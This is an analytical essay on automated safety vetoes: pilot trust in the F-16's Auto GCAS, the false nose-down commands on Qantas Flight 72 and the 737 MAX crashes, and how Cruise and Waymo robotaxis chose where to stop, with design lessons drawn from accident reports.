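Shortly before Auto GCAS reached the squadrons, researchers interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) and *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) apparently describe the same group. The 14 men and one woman were aged 28 to 65 and had a median of two and a half years' experience with the system. Each filled in an online questionnaire and then gave an interview of 20 to 60 minutes, and the researchers looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

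Avoiding false alarms mattered most to these pilots. They said Auto GCAS did not take over sooner than they would have pulled up themselves, which was the purpose of the 1.5-second criterion. Lyons and colleagues report that pilots became much more accepting of the system once they no longer feared interference. They also trusted it because it had worked reliably in tests and because it uses the same maneuver that pilots learn for escaping from a dive.

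Seeing the system work also seems to have helped. The test pilots saw it work in flight, but a video may be enough. In later interviews, an expert showed fighter pilots footage of a related system, which prevents mid-air collisions, handling a close pass at high speed. The interviewers noticed an almost immediate effect on the pilots' trust, though they did not measure it.

Lyons and colleagues mention the off switch only to explain why trust matters, since a pilot who distrusts the system can disable it. The switch might also make pilots more willing to accept a computer that can take the controls, but Lyons and colleagues do not report that it increased anyone's trust.

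The pilots were comfortable with a lot of automation. On a ten-level scale, where level 10 leaves everything to the computer, most of them chose level 7 for Auto GCAS. At that level the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Eleven pilots also marked on a graph how much they trusted the system and how capable they thought it was, both at first and after gaining experience. At first they tended to trust it less than its capability warranted. After gaining experience, their trust tended to nearly match its capability but remained slightly below it.

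*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues) found much the same among engineers who had worked on the system. Fifteen answered a survey and 12 gave interviews. Of those surveyed, 80% chose level 7, and they said their trust came from test data. One engineer, asked to mark where pilots would fall on the graph, marked one point for trust that the system would save the aircraft and another for trust that it would not interfere with the mission. It makes sense to separate these because trust that the system will save the aircraft depends on a low miss rate, while trust that it will not interfere depends on a low false-alarm rate, and a pilot could easily have one without the other.

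The interviews also turned up reasons why pilots might reject a system that works. Some pilots thought Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues but that they were too competent to need it themselves. The researchers heard gossip that it had failed to prevent a crash, when the aircraft did not have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had flown with something else. Pilots also said they would trust a new technology more readily if it were presented by a fellow pilot rather than a manager or an engineer.

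All of this comes from people with a stake in the system. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that helping to develop it may have biased the test pilots in its favour, and that pilots who hadn't helped might react differently. The researchers had ties to the system too, since Mark Skoog, who directed the 1998 flight tests, co-wrote all three papers.

### Why pilots accept a takeover but resent a warning

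Niedober and colleagues use timing to explain why pilots who switched off warnings would accept a computer that takes the controls. An alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react to a warning and reliably begin a proper recovery, but pilots regard a recovery as premature if it begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A warning given 2 seconds ahead is therefore a nuisance, and a later one may not leave enough time to react. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time, so it can wait until the pilot would no longer object.

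They conclude from this that nobody can design a warning system free of nuisances. That may be too strong, because the 1.5-second figure measures when pilots want a recovery to begin, not whether they would object to a quiet signal a little earlier. Test pilots gave Lyons and colleagues mostly favourable comments about the chevrons that appear on the display before a recovery. They liked knowing what the computer was about to do, and a busy pilot can ignore chevrons more easily than a voice saying "pull up".

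### Pilots in the squadrons

Operational pilots did not help design the system, so their opinions are better evidence of whether it suits the people who have to fly with it. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes the Air Force's plan to study these pilots for four years, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea and a large survey released in April 2015.

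*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found in its first year of interviews that F-16 pilots generally liked Auto GCAS and trusted it about as much as they should. One reason was its record of saving lives, which included two rescues in its first four months of service. According to Air Force Magazine, the second pilot rescued wrote to thank the developers and said he had personally known the pilots who died in the two most recent F-16 crashes. Because the community is so small, a single rescue can probably persuade pilots more than test results can.

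Pilots' trust also depended on what they blamed when something went wrong. Ho and colleagues list "attributing system faults to hardware problems" among the factors that shaped trust. Auto GCAS was purely a software update on the first F-16s to receive it, so a pilot could blame a fault on the aircraft's equipment and still believe that the software made good decisions.

Blaming the hardware may often be correct, but a hardware fault can still leave the pilot without protection. A pilot who blames the hardware can learn something useful by asking which failures disable the system, but one who thinks no more about it may be trusting the system too much.

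The interviewers were surprised that pilots said activations did no harm to reputation, and that the chevrons seemed able to change how pilots fly on operations.

Surveys covered more pilots in less depth. One survey of 142 Air Force fighter pilots linked their trust to their own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situation they were in. Only about 12% (roughly 17 pilots) said they had experienced an activation. The rest had to judge the system from briefings, stories and their own flights in which it had not activated. That is to be expected with a monitor that rarely intervenes, but it left most of these pilots with little direct evidence of how well the system performs in an emergency.

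*An Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) also used survey answers from 142 operational F-16 pilots. They may well be the same pilots, so the two results should not count as independent support for each other. The paper tested a standard model of technology acceptance, in which people who find a technology easy to use are more likely to think it useful, and people who think it useful are more likely to use it. Structural equation modelling, which estimated these links together, showed a medium-sized link between ease of use and usefulness and a strong link between usefulness and use.

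The weaker link is not surprising, since Auto GCAS requires almost no effort from the pilot while it is running. The stronger link may mean that pilots leave the system on because they think it useful. But pilots might also come to think it useful after leaving it on for another reason, perhaps because their squadron expects them to. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

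Operational pilots shared the test pilots' dislike of interference. It was a leading concern in the later interviews with 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots about preventing mid-air collisions. Pilots feared that the system would stop them from intentionally flying close to another aircraft, such as in mock combat or to check a colleague's aircraft for battle damage.

### Does protection encourage riskier flying?

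Pilots who expect the computer to prevent a crash may take more risks. Three of the 15 test pilots said having Auto GCAS would change the way they fly, and Koltai and colleagues quote one who had already flown lower and felt more comfortable doing so. Fighter pilots have a reason to do this, since flying lower or pulling out of an attack later can be an advantage in combat.

The chevrons make it easier by showing roughly how much room is left. Test pilots disagreed about whether the display should show them by default. Those who tested the system during development typically wanted them off, fearing that pilots would use them to gauge how to fly near the ground. Those who tested it for operational use typically wanted them on, and some pilots pointed out that the chevrons let a pilot recover before the computer has to. Both groups could be right, since pilots could use the chevrons either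 to recover early or to fly just short of a takeover.

If Auto GCAS missed 2% of otherwise fatal dives, riskier flying would have to produce 50 times as many of them before as many pilots crashed as without the system. With a miss rate of 25%, four times as many would be enough. A very reliable monitor can therefore offset a large increase in risky flying, at least for the danger it guards against. But Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which by the Air Force Research Laboratory's count cause 24% of F-16 losses, and it goes into standby when the landing gear is down. If pilots became bolder in general, they would be taking some of the extra risk without protection.

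Evidence from other aircraft and from cars suggests that people do adjust their behavior to what the vehicle can do. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, a study of 13 pilots, quotes a light-aircraft pilot who flew more conservatively in planes that could not recover from a spin. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 drivers in three groups for four weeks. In the last two weeks, the drivers had higher odds of being distracted or taking both hands off the wheel when they used a system that kept the car in its lane than when they drove manually, although the pattern differed between the groups.

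The comparison with drivers is loose because a lane-keeping system works continuously, giving drivers hours of practice in relying on it, whereas most F-16 pilots never feel Auto GCAS take over. Pilots could more easily get into the habit of relying on the chevrons, which appear more often than recoveries happen. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment that would give the chevrons to only some pilots and compare how low each group flew. Flight records could also help. If rescues are now more frequent per flight hour than crashes were before 2014, pilots may be taking more risks, although some of the rescued pilots would have recovered without help.

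### Do false alarms destroy trust?

The fighter pilot quoted by Hobbs and colleagues thought a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. This reflects a common belief that people stop responding to automation that often gives false alarms. Lyons and colleagues cite experiments in which false alarms reduced trust, and their test pilots agreed.

Air traffic controllers provide a good test of this effect because they receive many false alerts. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined records of about 500 alerts, each telling a controller that two aircraft might pass too close together. Nearly half of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored more of the true ones or responded more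 slowly. Controllers had often spotted the problem and redirected an aircraft before the alert came.

So a high false-alarm rate does not always make people ignore a monitor. This may be partly because a conflict alert only provides information. A controller who gets a false alert loses a few seconds looking at the radar screen, sees that the aircraft will miss each other, and carries on. A false recovery, by contrast, takes control from the pilot during a 5 g pull-up, perhaps in the middle of an attack. The controller can also check each alert against independent information, so one false alert is no reason to ignore the next.

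This can't be the whole explanation, because the F-16's earlier systems also only gave warnings, and pilots switched them off. Those pilots were flying fast near the ground with little attention to spare, and the warnings were often about terrain they had already seen and intended to avoid. Controllers may find a false conflict alert easier to forgive if the two aircraft really were converging. The evidence is also different, because Wickens and colleagues analysed what controllers did, while the account of the F-16 warnings comes from the manager of the programme that replaced them.

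Operators may also keep using a system they do not fully trust. *Understanding Is Key* surveyed railway signallers about a system that sets train routes automatically. On average their trust in it was neutral, and they strongly disagreed that it worked well when services were disrupted. Even so, they did not disable it completely. The researchers suggest that signallers may learn when to rely on the system and take over at other times. An F-16 pilot can do something similar by choosing the "min" setting for low flying. Without such an option, a pilot who wanted to stop one kind of nuisance would have to give up all the protection.

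The studies do not report how often pilots switch Auto GCAS off. They collected pilots' opinions and did not count switch-offs from flight data. Even the "usage behavior" measure in the acceptance analysis came from a survey. Interviews are a good way to find out what pilots object to, and a handful revealed the disagreement over the chevrons, but they are much less reliable for estimating how common a behaviour is. Pilots who dislike the system may not volunteer, and those who do may be reluctant to tell Air Force researchers that they disable safety equipment.

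A low switch-off rate would not prove that pilots trust the system either. According to Edwards AFB, squadrons brief pilots on Auto GCAS, and the preflight checklist includes making sure it is on. Some may leave it on because the checklist requires it. A better test would be to compare how often the same pilots switched it off before and after a false recovery.

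## Aircraft protections that acted on false data: Qantas Flight 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The F-16's Auto GCAS disables itself when its checks find a broken input, but on 7 October 2008 the checks on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, let bad data through. The plane was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth in clear, smooth air when its flight computers pushed the nose down. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling.

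The computers were reacting to a stall that was not happening. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when the angle between it and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) becomes too large. The A330's computers automatically lower the nose to reduce an excessive angle. The real angle was 2.3 degrees, but the computers were using a figure of 26 degrees.

According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone.

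### How the spikes got through the filter

The A330 has three air data units, and each measures the angle of attack separately. Two minutes before the dive, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, for airspeed, angle of attack and other measurements, without marking them as invalid. Many of the spikes occurred because the unit put one measurement's label on another's value. The ATSB could not establish what triggered this.

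With three readings, the usual defence is to take the middle one, so that a single wild value has no effect. Airbus did this for most measurements but not for angle of attack. Sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the left one. The computers therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2, one from each side, and used a filter to keep spikes out of the average:

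1. The computers compared each reading with the middle one of the three, 25 times a second.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle reading, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If any reading stayed wrong for more than a second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the next average without comparing it with sensor 3 or limiting how far it could jump.

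A single short spike had no effect. Neither did a lasting error, because the computers rejected the unit within 1.2 seconds. But the computers used the false reading if a short spike was followed by another that was present 1.2 seconds after the first began. On Flight 72 the later spike was 50.6 degrees, and averaging it with the true reading of 2.3 degrees gave 26. Taking the median of the three readings instead would have given a value close to 2.3.

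Two functions then responded to the false figure by moving the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. High angle of attack protection, which prevents stalls, commanded 4 degrees of nose-down movement. A function that counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high speed commanded another 6, and the computers added the two together. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before he could bring it back up. Less than three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, though less sharply.

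### A flaw that came from a fix

Airbus had redesigned the software and added the 1.2-second hold after a problem on a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991. The two right-hand sensors were briefly wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the left one, which was correct. The hold could not be longer than 1.2 seconds, because a stored angle soon becomes too old to use while the aircraft is manoeuvring. The software therefore had to take a fresh reading when the hold ended, and it did not check that reading.

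Airbus's safety assessment had considered a false pitch-down "that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and rated it hazardous, one class below catastrophic. The engineers identified only one cause, two air data units failing together, and calculated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They assumed that no single unit could cause it. The manufacturer of the air data unit had not identified repeated spikes as a possible failure, and neither company had seen them before.

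The ATSB thinks the engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically checking how the filter handled every kind of input, especially when the filter switched modes. It also lists simple safeguards that would have helped, such as limiting how fast each reading could change or checking the angle of attack against the aircraft's pitch. But it warns that every extra check adds complexity and may introduce new errors, as the 1.2-second hold did.

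Flight 72 is the only known case of this flaw causing a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, by ATSB's count. The limit for a hazardous failure was one in 10 million hours, so ATSB considers the record acceptable. But one event in 28 million hours is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one in 6 million, which would exceed the limit.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told pilots to switch off any air data unit that showed this kind of fault. On 27 December 2008 the fault occurred on another Qantas A330, and the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, before it could cause a dive. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added a check that rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle of attack readings oscillate.

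### MCAS, a handling aid that could overpower the pilot

DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, according to Key.Aero. In both accidents, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when it should not have.

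MCAS was a handling aid, not a collision veto, so it did not detect terrain or take over to recover the aircraft from a dive. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on Lion Air 610, describes the purpose of MCAS as improving how the controls felt at unusually high angles of attack. MCAS did this by moving the stabiliser, the large adjustable surface on the tail, so that the nose had less tendency to rise and the pilot had to pull harder to raise it further. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

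MCAS is still relevant to safety vetoes because it could classify the aircraft's state as undesirable and move a control surface against the pilot's wishes. A correct activation improved the aircraft's handling, which is a smaller benefit than a veto usually provides. Auto GCAS, for example, can save an aircraft. Since a false MCAS activation could still cause a crash, the system needed particularly strong protection against false alarms.

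The 737 MAX has two angle of attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Each of the aircraft's two flight control computers reads the sensor on its own side. MCAS ran only on the active computer, which alternates from one flight to the next. At one point on the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one read minus 3, but MCAS did not compare them.

### The last minutes of Lion Air 610

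The flight recorder shows 21 MCAS activations in a little over five minutes. The crew, usually the captain, responded by pressing the trim switches on the control wheel, which adjust the stabiliser. This stopped MCAS and reset it, but if the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the nose down again.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim after each activation. This would have kept the effects from accumulating, but it could not have stopped the activations, because a broken sensor can keep reporting a high angle regardless of how the pilot trims.

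With the flaps up, MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than the pilot's switches could. In one exchange, MCAS trimmed the nose down by about 1.5 units in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds to restore 1.6 units. Even so, the trim readings after the crew's corrections stayed between 4.5 and 6.3 units, where a lower number means more nose-down trim.

The captain then handed control to the first officer, who pressed the switches more briefly. In the final minute, the first officer trimmed the nose up for about 10 seconds in total, while the automatic trim moved it down for more than 20 seconds. The trim fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. By then he was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force, but the aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

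### Why the crew could not easily defeat it

On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the stabiliser from trimming the nose down. MCAS had to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back, the pilot's most natural reaction, then no longer stopped the trim.

Either of two cutout switches behind the thrust levers would have stopped MCAS by removing power from the trim motor, but the crew first had to realise that the trim was the problem. According to Newser's *737 Max Sensor Faulted in Lion Air Crash*, neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS. Other problems also distracted them. The captain's column shook almost continuously to warn of a stall, the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and altitude, and air traffic control kept giving new headings. The first officer spent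 several minutes finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed.

Early in the flight, the crew extended the flaps, apparently without knowing that this kept MCAS from operating. About two and a half minutes later they retracted the flaps again, and the long series of MCAS activations began.

Boeing's safety case relied on pilots to handle a false activation. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, and it did not examine repeated false activations. It rated the failure "major", a class that does not include losing the aircraft. KNKT found that the assumptions about the pilots' response were wrong.

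KNKT's contributing factors, as reproduced by Aviation Safety Network, also include the crew's problems with manual flying, checklists and communication, all of which had appeared earlier in their training.

Investigators disagreed more openly about Ethiopian 302. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its comments in NTSB (2022) after the Ethiopian investigators left them out of their final report. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the board agreed that MCAS contributed to the crash but also blamed the crew's poor management of the situation and the airline's inadequate preparation. In further comments, NTSB (2023) raised concerns about several of the report's findings. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots'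 performance played a greater role than mistakes in design and certification.

Better-prepared crews might have survived both flights. But the US aviation regulator issued an emergency directive after the Lion Air accident, and it did not prevent the Ethiopian crash. Some startled crews will not diagnose a monitor's failure quickly, so a monitor that relies on them to do so will not always be safe.

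### How the two designs compare

#### Redundancy of sensors

Extra sensors help only if the software compares their readings before it acts. The A330 had three sensors, but its software skipped the comparison for one sample. The 737 MAX had two, and MCAS never compared them. Boeing changed MCAS to activate only if both sensors agree.

When two sensors disagree, MCAS can't tell which one is wrong, so it is safest doing nothing. This matters little because MCAS is a handling aid, but a stall protection system that did the same would leave the aircraft unprotected whenever one sensor broke. A third sensor can identify the wrong one, unless two are wrong together, as they were on the 1991 test flight.

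#### Limits on the size of a correction

The 10 degrees of elevator movement on Flight 72 was close to the most that the A330's two functions could command. The computers would also have disabled stall protection if the average angle had exceeded 30 degrees. A spike of 58 degrees instead of 50.6 would have done this, and the dive would have been gentler. Because of these limits, the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

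MCAS limited the size of each activation according to the angle of attack and the aircraft's speed, but several activations together could produce a far larger correction than a single one. Boeing's revised version limits the correction to what the pilot can always overcome by pulling on the column. Designers of a monitor that can act more than once need to limit the total correction as well as each individual one.

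#### Repeated activation

The A330 lost its stall protection around the time of the second dive because the dives had triggered fault detection. Each flight control computer has two channels that check each other. The channels read the sensors at slightly different moments, so spikes in the sensor data made their calculations disagree, and the computers shut down some of their functions. The ATSB expected this process to prevent a long series of equally severe dives.

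MCAS had no comparable limit. It reset each time the pilot corrected it, although a pilot reversing the same intervention 21 times is strong evidence that the monitor is wrong. Software that counted these reversals could have disabled MCAS after the first two or three. Boeing's revised version activates only once in response to a false angle of attack.

#### The operator's power to override

The Qantas captain lost control of the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first dive and 2.8 seconds in the second. He regained full control each time, soon enough to save the aircraft but not to prevent the injuries. The Lion Air pilots could reverse MCAS at any time with the trim switches, but only temporarily. To stop it for good, they had to work out what had gone wrong and use the cutout switches, which also disabled their own electric trim. An F-16 pilot can stop an Auto GCAS recovery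 by pressing a paddle on the stick, without first diagnosing the problem.

The Qantas crew faced a similar difficulty. Only switching off unit 1's air data would have prevented the first dive, but they received no message to do so. They received many other alerts, including stall and overspeed warnings. The ATSB concluded that most crews could not reasonably have identified the right action in the two minutes available. The crew in December switched off the air data in 28 seconds because they had a written procedure.

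### The case for keeping the protection

Neither manufacturer removed the function that had failed. The ATSB accepted a repair that kept the A330's stall protection, noting that a stall can be dangerous in a large aircraft and that manufacturers design aircraft to prevent it. Boeing kept MCAS with its new limits. Boeing and regulators made the changes during the worldwide grounding of the 737 MAX, which lasted 20 months according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*.

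There is much less evidence of these functions' benefits than of the harm they caused. The ATSB describes the injuries on Flight 72 in detail but does not say how many stalls the protection has prevented.

A rough comparison still favours stall protection. The known false activation injured 119 people and killed nobody in 28 million flight hours. If the protection prevented even one fatal stall in that time, it saved lives overall. It seems likely that it did, given how dangerous stalls are, but nobody has measured this. The original MCAS is much harder to defend, because it contributed to 346 deaths and its purpose was to improve handling in manoeuvres outside normal flying.

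Designers can also adjust when a protection acts, depending on where a false activation would do the most harm. Below 500 feet, the A330's stall protection waits until the angle of attack has been too high for two seconds. The computers reject a faulty unit after one second, so spikes from a single unit cannot cause a dive at that height, but the protection also responds later to a real stall. At higher altitudes it acts immediately. On Flight 72 the false angle stayed above the threshold for about 1.8 seconds in the first dive, so the same two-second wait would have prevented the stall protection's 4 degrees of elevator movement, but not the 6 degrees commanded by the other function.

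## Robotaxis that stopped in the wrong place: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

An aircraft's protections have to keep it flying, but a driverless car can usually stop. When the car can't continue its trip, it tries to reach a stopped state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". For example, a car that has lost a sensor might pull over, park and switch on its hazard lights.

The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading because the risk does not have to be the lowest available. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. J3016, the industry document that defines the term, excludes safety from its scope. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to require a minimum level of safety.

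Whether a car that has come to a stable stop is safe depends mostly on what is around it. A car parked at the kerb can stay there all night. A car stopped in the middle lane of a fast road may be hit from behind, and one stopped outside a fire station may delay a fire engine.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco, chose its backup actions according to how much of the car still worked:

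1. With a harmless fault, the car keeps working until the end of its shift.
2. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it finishes the trip under stricter limits and returns to the depot.
3. If the fault affects its driving, it pulls over at the side of the road.
4. If it loses part of its main driving system, it slows gradually and steers clear of places such as intersections.
5. If it loses the whole main system, it stops quickly in its lane.

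So a car with a more serious fault stops in a more dangerous place. This is hard to avoid, because pulling over requires working sensors and steering. But it means that a car is most likely to stop in traffic when it is least able to detect the danger.

### The Cruise accident

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in central San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She had cleared the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

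Cruise (2024) released an analysis it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, which reconstructed the accident from the robotaxi's data. The times below run from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
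| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch between its wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Koopman objects that the car had enough time. Both rely on the same calculation, in which the car avoids her only if it requests braking the instant she lands in its lane. Koopman also criticizes the software, more persuasively, because it did not account for a possible collision between her and the Nissan, even though the car had tracked her as she stopped in a traffic lane with the Nissan approaching.

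The dragging was a separate failure that began with a perception error. After a collision, Cruise's software determined which side of the car had been hit from the objects it had tracked just beforehand. The woman was so low and close to the car that its lidar (laser sensors) could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It rated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane rather than make an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this.

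The choice of backup action was also questionable. The software had failed to identify the woman as a pedestrian, but this didn't affect its response, because it treated anything it hit that was not a vehicle as a person. So the car drove off even though its software had registered a side impact with a person. Even if the impact had been on the side, the person might have fallen under the car or in front of a wheel.

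A car that stays in a traffic lane after a collision can cause a second crash or block an ambulance, so pulling over is usually right after a minor scrape with another vehicle. But to pull over safely after hitting a person, the car has to locate that person when its sensors are especially unreliable. Koopman argues that it should not move until it has unambiguously located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath.

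Koopman also recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them recalled seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. By then the car was already pulling over, because it had paused for only a twentieth of a second. A ten-second pause would have delayed other drivers only slightly and given a human the chance to keep the car still.

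The monitor that finally stopped the car was designed to detect mechanical faults, not people. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, which made one wheel turn by a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a loss of driving ability. If it had not registered that fault, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The car still took three seconds to stop after the software detected the fault, because its backup action for this kind of fault was to stop gradually.

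Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units of its driverless software. The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem, and according to Cruise, the car would have remained stationary with the update. Because that subsystem both located the impact and chose the response, the report does not show whether Cruise improved the perception, changed the rule for responding, or did both. A better rule would be the more robust repair, since it would still protect people when perception failed in a new way.

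California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide two days later.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to pull over quickly because it had faced heavy criticism when they blocked streets in earlier incidents. If so, pressure to prevent one kind of bad stop contributed to something much worse. Exponent's published findings do not address this explanation.

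### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also request confirmation from a remote worker that it can proceed, and it waits for an answer. This check is a safety veto that only a human can lift, and the backup action is to stay stopped at the junction.

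Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to rise well above their usual volume, and the answers slowed. Some cars stood at junctions where the signals were out, adding to the congestion. Waymo had been returning cars to the depot since about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 pm, it suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the remaining cars.

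Most crossings went well. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's blog post about the outage, counts more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed that day. But between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The count of stops is often misread as a number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

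In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. This suggests that many of the confirmation checks were nuisance interventions but doesn't prove it, because a remote worker may have given the car information it needed. Waymo acknowledges that unless an expert reviews each stop, it cannot always tell whether the help was necessary.

In the remaining stops, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, and Waymo notes that some of the cars were parked out of traffic. First responders moved at least two of the retrieved cars.

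At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA does not report that anyone was hurt as a result. These cases show that stopping can itself break a safety requirement, since the stationary cars were a hazard for the ambulance and the fire engines.

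Emergency services also had difficulty getting the cars moved. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the head of the city's emergency management department said that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The hotline was the backup for releasing cars that had stopped in the wrong place, so the same event slowed both the normal method and the emergency one.

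Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the individual cars, which did what their designers intended. But the designers had decided that a car should wait in place for an answer, which was safe only as long as answers came quickly.

### Why the queue failed all at once

Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose 800 cars share 10 remote workers, and each request takes half a minute to answer. Together the workers can answer 20 requests a minute.

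On an ordinary day, each car requests help once every 100 minutes, which produces 8 requests a minute on average. If the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in the same minute only about once every 10,000 minutes. By the standard formula for such queues, fewer than 1% of requests have to wait. The system looks very safe, and a larger fleet with proportionally more staff would look even safer, because the number of independent requests per minute varies less relative to its average as the fleet grows.

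Now the power fails, and every car starts meeting dark signals. Each asks once every 20 minutes of driving, so the fleet produces 40 requests a minute and the workers can answer only half of them. The queue does not grow forever, because a car that is waiting cannot reach another junction and ask again. If W cars are waiting, the other 800 − W are driving, and the number waiting grows each minute by

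(800 − W)/20 − 20 = 20 − W/20

After 10 minutes, about 157 cars are waiting. The number levels off at 400, when half the fleet is standing still and each new request takes 20 minutes to get an answer.

The only change is that the requests now have a common cause. Each car is as capable as before, and the workers are as fast. A test with one car, or with a hundred cars on an ordinary day, would not have revealed the problem.

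To keep up, the company would need at least twice as many workers, who would be busy only a fifth of the time on ordinary days. Reducing the number of requests would be cheaper than hiring them. If each car sent a request once every 50 minutes, the total would fall to 16 a minute and the original 10 workers could cope. Workers could also answer many requests at once, since most of the requests are about much the same problem. A worker who knows that a district has lost power can instruct every car there to treat dark signals as four-way stops.

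Real conditions can be worse than this example. Smith noticed in images from the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car stuck behind another can't move even after it gets an answer, so the order of the answers matters, and a system that treats each car separately may get that order wrong. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot receive an answer no matter how many people are available to give one.

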